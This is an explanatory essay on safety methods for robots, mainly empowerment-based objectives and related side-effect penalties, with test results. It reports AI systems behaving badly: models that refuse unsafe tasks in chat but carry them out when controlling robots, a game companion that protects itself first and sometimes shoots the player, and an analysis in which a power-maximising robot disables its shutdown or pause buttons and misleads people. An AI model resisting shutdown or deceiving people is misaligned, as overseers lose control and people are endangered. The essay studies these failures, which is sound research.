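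Hansen and Xu report that, in the developer's own tests, ER 2 followed safety instructions and detected nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models. It also halted a humanoid when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear. The model card from Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to a separate safety report for the agentic safety results. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in service, argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but not sufficient. A good score does not certify the whole machine or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

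### Why each robot keeps its own controllers

Google DeepMind uses controllers specific to each robot, rather than language models, to limit collisions and contact forces and to keep the robot stable. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that developers could pair the reasoning model among the first Gemini Robotics models with traditional safety-critical systems. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard has to get through all of them to cause an accident.

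Timing is one reason for the division. When Hansen and Xu tested how precisely ER 2 could locate a key event in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. A robot moving at 1 m/s covers almost a metre in that time. A controller that reads the joint sensors directly can respond much faster, and it can stop the robot pushing without first recognising what the robot has touched.

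Another reason is the lack of evidence about each body. A few hundred examples may be enough to teach a model to operate a new arm, but they reveal little about rare failures. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has about an 82% chance of not appearing in 200. Google DeepMind warns users that it has not tested its models on every make of robot and leaves them responsible for safe use. It also describes the models' ability to stop when a person enters the work area as ongoing research that lacks the guarantee of a safety-rated system.

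The division is imperfect. SiliconANGLE reports that Gemini Robotics 2 can adjust a humanoid's centre of gravity to reduce the risk of a fall, so a learned model now contributes to balance. A humanoid still needs some protection for when the model fails.

Controllers have the opposite weakness, because they enforce physical limits without recognising the objects involved. A force limit would let an arm gently place a pressurised can on a hot hob. Only a system that can recognise the can and the hob could prevent this.

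### How far language models answer the objection to rules in words

Salge and Polani doubted that robots and people could share a language, and language models have resolved much of that concern. They learn from text how people use a word like "harm", and a vision-language model can apply the word to camera images. In one Google DeepMind example, a model given a video of a child near a power socket identified electric shock as the danger. People still disagree about some cases. When Sermanet and colleagues' model refused to cut an egg on the grounds that it was a living thing, the researchers counted the refusal as a moral judgement, not a failure.

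The robot still has to sense the hazard. A language model would not help Robot D notice a pan on the stove, because the robot's scanner is at ankle height.

A model that can recognise a hazard does not always act on it. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) concludes that refusal "does not survive robot control". It tested seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on the same five unsafe tasks in text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. The tasks included putting a can of compressed air on a burner and pouring ammonia and bleach into the same cup.

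Part of the difficulty may be that hazards develop as the robot works. In a scene from *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, a person asks the robot to switch off the hob, then wants an aerosol can put down on it and insists that the hob is fine because it is off. The model has to take into account that a hob stays hot for a while, much as R1 needed to take into account that the bomb would move with its wagon.

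A robot also needs knowledge of its own body, which general text does little to provide. A model may correctly decide to move a cup of hot coffee away from a child, but to do so safely the robot must predict where its elbow will go, how quickly it can accelerate without spilling, and how far the arm will travel after a command to stop. Engineers can write some of these facts into a constitution, as in the 10 kg example, but ASIMOV-2.0 found that even the best model it compared broke such limits in more than a third of cases. ER 2 follows them better than earlier models, but a model can follow a stated limit without being able to predict how the robot will move.

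*Tripwire* (2026) tests a way to make up for some of this. A language-model agent writes its own interrupts in advance, so that the robot can react to a person without waiting for the agent to think. In 168 scenes, a robot policy on its own touched the person in 86. Adding an ordinary language-model agent reduced this to 66, and the interrupts reduced it to 32. The robot also gave up more often when a person was present, with 71 of the 168 attempts ending in neither success nor contact, compared with 45 when nobody was there. In a set of 40 scenes, the robot touched the person in 9 when GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the interrupts and in 17 when Claude Opus 5.5 did.

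## Empowerment as a safety principle without language

Seven years before AutoRT's constitution, Salge and Polani proposed doing without verbal rules. Their robot would compare possible situations by a number called empowerment, which it calculates from a model of how actions change what someone senses. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had introduced the measure in 2005 as a general-purpose motive for artificial agents.

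Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry to what it later senses. It is high when the agent can do many things with different and predictable results, and zero when nothing it does makes a difference it can perceive. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, start by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because a corkscrew adds to what they could do.

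Salge and Polani meant empowerment to run alongside the robot's main job, not to be a complete account of ethical behaviour. It would help the robot choose between equally good ways of doing the job and suggest what to do in situations nobody had planned for. They also wanted an alternative to the kill switch for cases in which stopping is dangerous. *Asimov's laws won't stop robots harming humans*, in The Conversation, gives the example of a care robot catching someone who falls.

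### Measuring options in bits

The calculation treats the path from actions to later sensor readings as a communication channel. Engineers use the same mathematics to work out how much data a noisy telephone line can carry. The choice of action is the message, and the sensors are the receiver.

Let A stand for the action, S for the sensor reading that follows it, and r for the state of the world at the start. The definition uses four terms from information theory:

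- Entropy, H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), is the uncertainty about the reading before it arrives. Four equally likely readings have an entropy of 2 bits, and a reading that is certain has an entropy of 0.
- Conditional entropy, H(S|A), is the uncertainty that remains about the reading once the action is known.
- Mutual information, I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A), is the difference between the two. It measures how much the action reveals about the reading.
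- Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce.

Empowerment in state r is the capacity of the channel from actions to sensors:

E(r) = max over p(a) of I(A; S | r)

Here p(a) is the probability of choosing action a. Because empowerment takes the maximum over p(a), it measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it usually does. For example, if someone always takes the lift, the mutual information for their actual habits is zero because their action never varies, but the maximum also takes into account that they could use the stairs.

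For the same reason, a robot that maximises empowerment does not try out all its options. It uses the formula to score the states it could move to, then moves to the one with the highest score. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent at the top of a cliff. A position at the edge may score well because it adds the option of jumping. But the agent does not jump, because it would then be broken or face a long climb. If its movements are unreliable, it might fall by accident, so the best position is a little further back.

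To look further ahead, the calculation uses a sequence of actions instead of a single action, and takes the sensor reading after the last action. The number of steps in the sequence is the time horizon.

### A robot in someone's way

Suppose a person on a grid can move one square north, east, south or west, or stay put, and senses only which square they are on. Each action has one certain result, so H(S|A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S). H(S) is greatest when every reachable square is equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable squares. With five squares, it is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

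Now a robot parks on the square to the east. If the person tries to move east, they stay where they are, which is the same result as staying put. Four distinct outcomes remain, and empowerment falls to log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Each further obstacle costs more than the one before:

| Neighbouring squares blocked | Distinct outcomes | Person's empowerment | Cost of the latest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
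| 0 | 5 | 2.32 bits | – |
| 1 | 4 | 2.00 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 2 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 3 | 2 | 1.00 bit | 0.58 bits |
| 4 | 1 | 0 bits | 1.00 bit |

Blocking a person's last way out reduces their empowerment about three times as much as blocking the first. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore have a stronger reason to keep an exit clear when it was the only one left, even without a rule about exits.

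Unpredictable results also reduce empowerment, even if every place remains reachable. Someone who can step left or right has 1 bit of empowerment. If a jittery robot knocks them to the wrong side one time in ten, H(S|A) is no longer zero and they have 0.53 bits. If it does so half the time, they have none, because their choice no longer affects where they end up.

Klyubin and colleagues found that empowerment over five steps in a ten-by-ten maze ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable squares), depending on where the agent stood.

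### Three quantities in place of three laws

Salge and Polani apply the formula to three combinations of actions and sensors. Each stands in for one of Asimov's laws.

| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose sensors | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | First Law: protection |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | Second Law: responsiveness |
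| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Third Law: self-preservation |

In each case, the robot chooses its action to maximize the quantity. When that quantity is human empowerment, the robot avoids getting in the person's way and acts against anything that would disable them. The formula scores only the resulting state, so it doesn't distinguish harm the robot causes from harm it fails to prevent, for which Asimov needed a separate clause.

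A rule that only forbade harm might lead a robot to lock people away for their own safety. Salge raised this possibility in Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, recalling Asimov robots that end up putting people in safe containers. Someone in a container is unhurt but has very few options, so their empowerment is low.

Transfer empowerment is high when the person's actions make a difference to what the robot senses. It gives the robot a reason to stay where the person can affect it, which need not be physically close. It also rewards the robot for reacting reliably. If a robot always moved the way someone pointed, the gesture would determine the robot's later position, so the robot's sensor readings would carry information about the gesture.

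However, the formula rewards any consistent reaction, even the wrong one. A robot that always went left when someone pointed right would score as highly as one that went right. Salge and Polani expect people to learn how the robot reacts and to use their movements as simple commands. The robot then doesn't need to interpret language, but people have to work out which movements produce which reactions, and the result falls well short of obeying a spoken order.

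Robot empowerment drops to zero when the robot breaks down, so engineers do not have to add a separate penalty for destruction. In earlier simulations, maximising empowerment balanced a pendulum and kept a bicycle upright without anyone specifying balance as a goal. Falling over lowers a bicycle's empowerment because it can no longer go in any of the many directions open to it when balanced.

### The robot that avoided tight passages

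Only one of the demonstrations used a physical robot. Leu, Ristić-Durrant and colleagues (2013) built a robot with two driven wheels that followed a co-worker around a room with obstacles. They trained its forward model on 950 recorded data points to predict how wheel speeds would change the robot's position and heading. They calculated the robot's empowerment at points across the room in advance. It was high on open floor and low in corners and near obstacles.

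While following the person, the robot raised the scores of places near them and headed for the highest-scoring point nearby. It went around the obstacles to a point that was no closer to the person than the position straight behind them, but left it more ways to continue. Salge and Polani report that it avoided a narrow passage between itself and the person, where it would have had less room to move.

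The co-worker's safety depended on other parts of the system. Leu and colleagues hand-coded the robot's following behaviour and set the score to zero everywhere within a metre of the person. A separate circuit cut power to the wheels if the laser scanner detected anything in a rectangular zone in front of the robot. The forward model did not include the person's behaviour. The experiment therefore tested only one of the three quantities, robot empowerment, which substitutes for the Third Law.

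### A shutdown zone and a laser

In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, the robot shut down whenever it came within a fixed distance of a person. The robot's empowerment was zero inside that circle and lower than normal just outside, because the person might step towards it. Salge and Polani estimated this risk from 2,000 random paths the person could take over the next three steps. When they replaced the random paths with a better prediction of where the person was heading, the robot could stay closer to the person on the opposite side without losing as much empowerment.

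A robot that maximised only its own empowerment would thus tend to stay out of reach of anyone who could switch it off. Transfer empowerment has the opposite effect, because a person near the edge of the circle can stop the robot by stepping forward or let it run by stepping back. Transfer empowerment was therefore higher in a ring around the person, exactly where the robot's own empowerment began to fall, since the person gained control over the robot's position as the robot lost it. Whether the robot stays within reach of its off switch depends on how much weight the designer gives each quantity.

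In another version, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see them. Transfer empowerment was then high in places with a clear view of the person, except inside the shutdown circle, where the robot could not react.

The clearest demonstration of protection involved a laser beam that blocked a person's path but did not damage the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in front of the beam, because they could then walk past. This helped only when the person was close enough to the beam to cross it within the time horizon. Positions right beside the person scored badly because the robot was in the person's way. If the robot was far away, its exact position made no difference.

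### The companion that saved itself first

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used the same ideas to control a computer character that accompanies a player through a dungeon. The companion chose the action with the highest weighted sum of three scores: 0.5 times the player's empowerment, 0.3 times the transfer empowerment and 0.2 times its own empowerment. They measured transfer empowerment in the opposite direction, from the companion's actions to the player's sensors. Including this term made the companion follow the player into narrow corridors, which it would not enter when it maximised only its own empowerment.

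Salge and Polani prefer the direction from person to robot. A robot can adjust its own reactions to become more responsive, but it should not expect the person to adjust. The reverse direction also gives the robot an incentive to take control away from the person.

In one scene, two enemies threatened the companion and the player at once. The companion got itself out of danger, then shot the enemy that threatened the player, then dealt with the other. Only the player had enough health to survive a hit. Asimov's ranking of the laws would have required the companion to protect the player first. Salge and Polani argue that the player may be better off losing a little health and keeping the companion, if the companion's forward model correctly predicts how much damage the hit will do.

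The companion also behaved in unwanted ways. It stayed out of the player's line of fire because its model assumed that the player acted at random, which included shooting it. The developers replaced this with a "trust assumption" that the player would not wipe out the companion's empowerment. Salge also told Quanta Magazine that the companion would occasionally shoot the player. A player with ten health points could lose eight or nine and still have the same options over the next few moves, so the injury hardly changed the player's empowerment. The developers made lost health reduce the player's abilities in the model, and gave the player's empowerment more weight than the companion's.

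These demonstrations show that the formula can produce sensible behaviour. They are weak evidence of safety because Guckelsberger and colleagues assessed the companion qualitatively, in scenes they had designed to test particular duties, and extended the method when a scene exposed a problem. Neither they nor Salge and Polani measured how often the robot or companion would fail in new scenes.

### The same formula for any body

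The formula contains only actions and sensor readings, and every robot has both. Salge and Polani want a measure whose values reflect a robot's body but which engineers do not have to redefine for each new robot or change in morphology. In the laser example, the same formula would lead robots with different bodies to behave differently. A robot too short to interrupt the beam would get no higher score for standing in front of it. A robot that the laser could damage would have to weigh the person's gain in empowerment against its own loss.

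Salge and colleagues describe an experiment by Klyubin and colleagues that supports part of this claim. A simulated agent moved around a grid with a box in the middle. Klyubin and colleagues varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense the box's position, then calculated the agent's empowerment over five steps.

| | Agent can push the box | Agent cannot push the box |
|---|---|---|
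| Agent senses the box | Higher near the box | Lower near the box |
| Agent does not sense the box | The same everywhere | Lower near the box |

An agent that can push and sense the box benefits from being near it, because it can then bring about more situations that it can tell apart. If it cannot push the box, the box is only an obstacle. The best place to stand changed with the agent's body, even though the formula and layout stayed the same.

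None of Salge and Polani's demonstrations gave the same task to robots with different bodies. The box experiment came nearest to comparing bodies, but it had no person in it, and the agent maximised its own options.

The project behind the follower robot could have made such a comparison. In *Information-Theoretic Measures as a Generic Approach to Human-Robot Interaction*, Salge, Glackin and colleagues describe two machines meant to share the same general methods: the follower, and a powered leg brace on a mobile platform that helps patients relearn walking. They report testing empowerment only on the follower, and say they planned to evaluate the human partner's empowerment. Salge told Quanta Magazine that the version for a robot and a person was not yet on any real robot. The claim that the protective part works for every body therefore rested on the form of the formula, at least until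 later researchers tried empowerment on more robots, including some cited in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020).

### What the designer still has to choose

Salge and Polani say that empowerment has very few parameters, mainly the time horizon, though they acknowledge that the choice of sensors and actuators is a less obvious one. Both can change what the robot protects, as can the weights and the model of the person.

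The horizon determines which obstacles matter. In the grid example, a robot on the square to the east reduces the person's empowerment by 0.32 bits over one step. Over two steps, it reduces the reachable squares from 13 to 11, a loss of 0.24 bits. Over five steps, it reduces them from 61 to 58, a loss of only 0.07 bits, because the person has time to walk around it. If the horizon is long enough to reach every square from every other, all positions have the same score (about 6.64 bits with 100 squares), and the robot can't use empowerment to choose its actions.

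The choice of sensors determines which differences count towards empowerment. In Salge and Polani's two-dimensional simulations, the person sensed only their own position. A burn on the hand would not reduce such a person's empowerment, since they could still walk to all the same places. The companion that shot the player is an example of this failure. Adding pain or damage to the model would correct it, but someone would have to decide which injuries to include and how to represent them, which brings back much of the difficulty of defining "harm".

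Human empowerment and transfer empowerment would be identical if the person and the robot could both sense everything. A designer who works in simulation therefore has to restrict what each of them senses before the two quantities can have different values.

A robot also needs a way to detect the person, a list of what they can do and a description of what they perceive. Salge and Polani consider this a hard problem, but one that engineers could solve once and reuse in many situations. This reuse is limited because people's bodies differ too. A cable across the floor barely restricts someone who can step over it, but it may block a wheelchair user from half the room, and a robot with a standard model of a walking person would leave it there.

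For movements that vary continuously, the designer has to assume a level of noise. Without noise, a position sensor could distinguish infinitely many outcomes, and empowerment would be infinite. Halving the assumed size of the noise can increase empowerment by as much as one bit for each independent direction of movement. For an arm with seven joints, the increase could be as much as seven bits without any change to the arm.

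### Weights that do not transfer between bodies

Guckelsberger and colleagues found their weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by experiment. They report that the same values worked in all their scenes, but every scene had the same kind of companion. A robot with a different body would have a different amount of empowerment to lose, so the same weights could produce different priorities.

Suppose a robot can save a person from losing 1 bit of empowerment, but only by destroying itself. Leaving transfer empowerment aside, the weighted benefit is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A simple cart with five distinct outcomes would lose 2.32 bits, or 0.46 after weighting, so it sacrifices itself. An arm that can reach 1,000 distinguishable positions would lose 9.97 bits, or 1.99 after weighting, so it would sacrifice itself only if the person stood to lose more than about 4 bits.

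Speedy's manufacturer strengthened the Third Law because the robot was expensive. Fixed weights would have a similar effect on any robot with many joints, probably without anyone intending it. To avoid this, engineers would have to set new weights for each robot or find a way to put different robots' empowerment on a common scale.

Strictly ranking the three quantities would remove the need for weights, but Salge and Polani reject this. Almost every movement changes the person's empowerment slightly, so a robot that put human empowerment first would hardly ever use the other two quantities to choose an action. Dennis and Fisher's ranking program avoided this problem because its proposals could tie under the First Law, but continuous scores such as empowerment rarely tie exactly.

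Whether a weight is positive or negative also matters. *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, 2018) uses the same framework to create opponents that choose actions to increase their own empowerment and decrease the player's. The framework protects a person only because the designer chose to count that person's options as a benefit. With a negative weight, the same formula would work just as well for a robot designed to trap someone.

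### Computing cost and learning

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions per step, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost 10 million of ten. The number also depends heavily on the robot's body. If each joint of a seven-joint arm can move forwards, move back or stay still, the arm has 2,187 actions at every step and about 5 × 10¹⁶ sequences of five steps.

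Salge and Polani list several shortcuts for calculating empowerment. A program can try a sample of the action sequences, or keep only those that contribute most and build longer ones from them. For continuous movement, it can treat the effect of actions as roughly linear with random noise. Leu and colleagues used this method, which is much faster to calculate. Neural networks can also estimate empowerment, in one case without an explicit forward model. Salge told Quanta Magazine that the amount of computation needed was the main reason for using a game instead of a real robot.

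Most of the methods also require a forward model. This model only has to relate the robot's actions to its next sensor readings and need not describe the whole world. But it is specific to the robot's body, so the wheel speeds that Leu and colleagues recorded would be of no use for an arm.

A robot that learns its model as it goes may behave oddly at first. In the formula, uncertainty reduces empowerment equally whether the world is random or the model is poorly trained. A new robot might therefore avoid people only because it could not yet predict them, and so miss the experience it needed to learn. Salge and Polani suggest that such robots may need an organised period of socialisation, somewhat like a young animal's.

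### Plans that cannot change midway

Empowerment calculations usually assume that the agent picks a whole sequence of actions in advance and doesn't adjust it to what it sees along the way. Suppose a robot is about to block one of two doorways, and the person will see which one before they get there. The person can always take the open doorway, but the calculation assumes they commit to one beforehand, so their plan fails half the time and the robot underestimates their options.

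In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected that accounting for reactions would make little difference in most scenarios and would greatly increase the computation needed. In 2017, Salge and Polani considered accounting for them important when robots and people are together. In their mirroring example, a robot's reactions could greatly increase transfer empowerment, but the standard calculation could not properly represent a robot that reacts to a person within the time horizon.

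### Harm that comes later

Salge and Polani consider the method best suited to obstruction and to dangers with immediate consequences, such as a bullet or a fall into a pit. They compare longer-term harms to those addressed by environmental laws, which prevent later damage by limiting what people may do now. A robot with a short horizon would count such a limit as a loss and miss the benefit.

The same problem could arise at home. A safety gate at the top of the stairs reduces the number of places a toddler can reach. If the forward model did not predict a fall within the horizon, a robot that maximised the toddler's empowerment would open the gate. A written rule about stair gates would handle this case better, but someone would have to anticipate the need for it.

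### Whether one quantity could replace all three

The mathematics allows a longer horizon, and Salge and Polani conjecture that a long enough one would make two of their three quantities unnecessary. They imagine a robot that can either scratch one person slightly or allow the destruction of every robot on Earth. The Three Laws, read strictly, forbid the scratch. But without robots, people would lose much help and protection in the following years, so their long-term empowerment would be lower.

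On this view, people build robots to increase their own options. A robot that maximised human empowerment over a long horizon would keep itself in working order because it could not help anyone if it broke, and it would respond to people because its responses extend what they can do. Self-preservation and responsiveness would be short-term proxies for a single long-term aim. The calculation would give the right trade-off between them, so designers would no longer have to tune the weights by hand.

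The conjecture would also help with differences between bodies. Extra joints would no longer raise the value of the arm in the earlier example in themselves, since they would count only for what they let people do. But Salge and Polani support the idea only with a thought experiment, not a simulation, and it depends on the things that are hardest to supply: a very long horizon, which makes the computation grow exponentially, and a forward model that stays accurate over years.

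Measuring empowerment over a long horizon also gives little weight to brief harms. The parked robot reduced the person's empowerment by 0.32 bits over one step but by only 0.07 over five, because they had time to get round it. Over a year, holding someone against a wall for a minute would barely reduce their empowerment, provided that it did no lasting damage. A robot would still need a short-horizon measure, or some other limit on contact, to make it let go.

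## Later tests of empowerment and of related measures

The only physical robot in Salge and Polani's paper maximised its own options and not a person's. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested the other half of the idea on people, which they believed nobody had done before. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and added a bonus for the person's empowerment:

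reward = ordinary reward + c × person's empowerment

The ordinary reward covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, and c determines how much the person's options count.

### Clearing a path without knowing the destination

Assistants are usually designed to infer a person's goal and help them reach it. Du and colleagues compared this approach with theirs on a grid where heavy blocks boxed in a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. Each result comes from 100 trials, and a trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The brackets give the average number of steps in successful trials.

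| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference failed when the assistant guessed wrong and put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, so the assistant got no further clue about the goal. Maximising empowerment avoided this failure but took more steps, because the assistant also opened paths that the person did not need.

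The test with people used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. A copilot program could change the player's commands but could not see the flags. Calculating empowerment was too slow for live play, so Du and colleagues used a rough proxy, which was how widely the lander's final positions varied across ten simulated random continuations. Twenty people played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with a bonus based on this proxy and 50 with one trained without the bonus. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it.

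The bonus helped mainly by making the lander slower and more stable. Players agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They also rated their own control over the lander higher with this copilot, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

### Learning which of a person's actions matter

The proxy worked less well in more complicated settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a learned estimate. One neural network learns to match a situation and the person's action with the situations that followed, and another does the same without seeing the action. The assistant earns a reward when the first network predicts the future much better than the second, because this means the person's action made a difference.

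On the grid with two blocks, both methods eventually did about equally well. On harder versions with up to ten blocks, the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random, and the new one did much better than the older one. Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a cooking game for two, with a simulated cook that had learned to imitate people. The scores were:

| Kitchen | New method | Infers the cook's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
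|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random helper is the most informative comparison because it beat both older methods by a wide margin in the cramped room. The new method scored 21% to 40% higher than the random helper. No real person took part, and the assistant had to observe all of the cook's actions, which would be harder in a real kitchen.

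Myers and colleagues also drop the maximum from the definition of empowerment. Their measure, effective empowerment, includes only the effect of what the person actually does. This is easier to estimate and focuses the assistant's help on outcomes the person tends to pursue. But if someone always took the lift, a robot could block the stairs without reducing their effective empowerment. The loss would matter only when the lift broke down or the building caught fire.

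### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by the goals they could attain. Their robot doesn't guess which goal the person has. It considers a wide range of possible goals and estimates the probability C that the person would attain each one if they wanted it, with a discount for delay. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive this formula from a list of desired properties:

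power = log₂ of the sum of C² over all possible goals

Squaring gives more weight to reliable outcomes. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two different results, can attain any of four goals with probability ½. The squared probabilities add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, so this person has log₂(1) = 0 bits.

The estimate of C allows for human error, but empowerment as Salge and Polani defined it does not. A robot that maximised their measure would offer as many options as possible, but people choose less accurately when they have more options. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the best number of options is roughly e^β − 1, where β describes how reliably the person chooses, so with β = 2 the robot would offer about six. The robot would also ask for confirmation of some orders. In one version of the model, if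 people made mistakes 10% of the time, the robot would wait for an order and one confirmation before acting.

The 2025 paper tested the approach on a small grid with one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is a proof of concept, since the task has an obvious solution and the main text does not compare the method with any others. The 2026 paper is entirely theoretical.

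### Penalising side effects without naming them

Two related measures discourage a robot from changing the world more than its task requires. Neither needs a list of things to leave alone.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily the robot can get from one state of the world to another. Let N be the number of steps it takes to get from state x to state y, and let γ be a discount between 0 and 1. The reachability of y from x is

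R(x, y) = max over policies of the expected value of γᴺ

If γ is 1, this is simply the best probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability compares the present state x with a baseline b, the state that would have followed if the robot had done nothing:

penalty = average over all states y of max(0, R(b, y) − R(x, y))

The penalty counts only losses in the robot's ability to reach states. Suppose a robot can be on the left or right of a room, and a cabinet can be against the wall or across the doorway, which makes four states. The robot pushes the cabinet across the doorway. If it can only push, it can't bring the cabinet back, so it has lost two of the four states and the penalty is ½ (with γ = 1). If it can also pull, it has lost nothing and the penalty is 0. In both cases, a person who is too weak to move the cabinet can't get through the doorway.

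Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure what the robot could still achieve on a set of other tasks, called auxiliary tasks. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward it could collect on task i after taking action a in state s, and let a₀ be the action of doing nothing. The robot then maximises

ordinary reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / ΣQᵢ(s, a₀)

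Suppose a robot could still earn 8 points on one auxiliary task and 4 on another if it waits, but 2 and 5 if it pushes the cabinet. The penalty for pushing is (6 + 1)/12, or about 0.58. With λ = 1, the robot pushes the cabinet only if that earns more than 0.58 in ordinary reward. The penalty counts gains as well as losses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that this helps to avoid giving the robot a reason to preserve or manipulate particular abilities.

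*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that randomly generated auxiliary tasks were enough in simple environments. The agents still did their main task and avoided side effects that nobody had specified.

Both measures depend heavily on the robot's body. Relative reachability requires the set of possible states and a model of how the robot's actions change the state. Attainable utility preservation can learn its values by trial and error, but it needs a list of the robot's actions and a suitable way of doing nothing to serve as a baseline. A cart can stand still, but a two-legged robot in mid-stride would fall if its motors stopped, so an engineer would have to choose another baseline for it.

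The cabinet example points to a more serious limitation for human safety. Heitzig and Potham observe that both measures concern what the robot can do, not what people can do. A stronger robot can undo more of its own actions, so relative reachability would give it more freedom to rearrange a room around someone who can't move things back.

### More options are not the same as welfare

People often give up options to get something they want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. Nobody would want a robot to discourage them from having the child. Du and colleagues saw a simple version of this problem in Lunar Lander. When they gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the copilot kept the lander hovering, where it could still go almost anywhere, and prevented the player from landing.

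One reply is that options help people on average, even if they don't help with every goal. Myers and colleagues proved a version of this. Let E be effective empowerment, J the average reward the person obtains, and β again how reliably they choose. Over a long enough horizon,

J ≥ (e/β) × √E

High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward across a person's possible goals. The proof assumes that these goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, and that a person could eventually reach any state. Real goals are not spread evenly, since hardly anyone wants to be locked in a confined space, for example. A robot can also obstruct a family's particular goal even when the average over all possible goals is good.

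A better reply is to use information about goals when it is available. Du and colleagues found that goal inference was faster when the list of candidates was short and correct, and they suggested combining the two methods. Heitzig and Potham propose something similar for their measure. The robot would start by weighting all goals equally, then favour those that the person's behaviour suggests are more likely. This would probably have let the player land, but it brings back some of the risk of a wrong guess, which was the reason for avoiding goal inference.

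The objection also applies to people who want less help. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, a robot that maximises human power would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its assistance. If it considered itself useful enough, it might disable the pause button too. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them to coordinate. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call these effects undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. Because the formula can favour such behaviour, there seems to be a strong reason not to rely on it alone as a safety rule.

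### Helping one person can restrict another

Most of these experiments involved one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They generated 400 small grid layouts with a user, a bystander, walls and movable boxes, and trained assistants to help only the user. Some assistants maximised the user's effective empowerment and others inferred the user's goal. Yang and colleagues then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment with these assistants than with one that moved at random.

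This happened in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander began in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user did not need that corner. The rate was highest for goal-inferring assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps, which they did whenever it tried to move near the user.

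The experiment shows that an assistant can take away a stranger's options without malice, by following its objective correctly. The percentages do not estimate how often this would happen in a home, because the program that generated the layouts deliberately boxed the user in, and a five-by-five grid leaves little room to go around an obstacle.

Yang and colleagues tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user obtained less reward. This method also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic in a crowd.

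A plain sum also allows the assistant to take everything from one person if others gain enough. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that resists this. If person h has Iₕ bits, the combined score is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·Iₕ)

where a larger ξ gives more protection to whoever has the least power. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ = 1. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so P is 0. If the robot takes away one person's only bit, that person's term rises to 1, and P is negative however much the other person gains.

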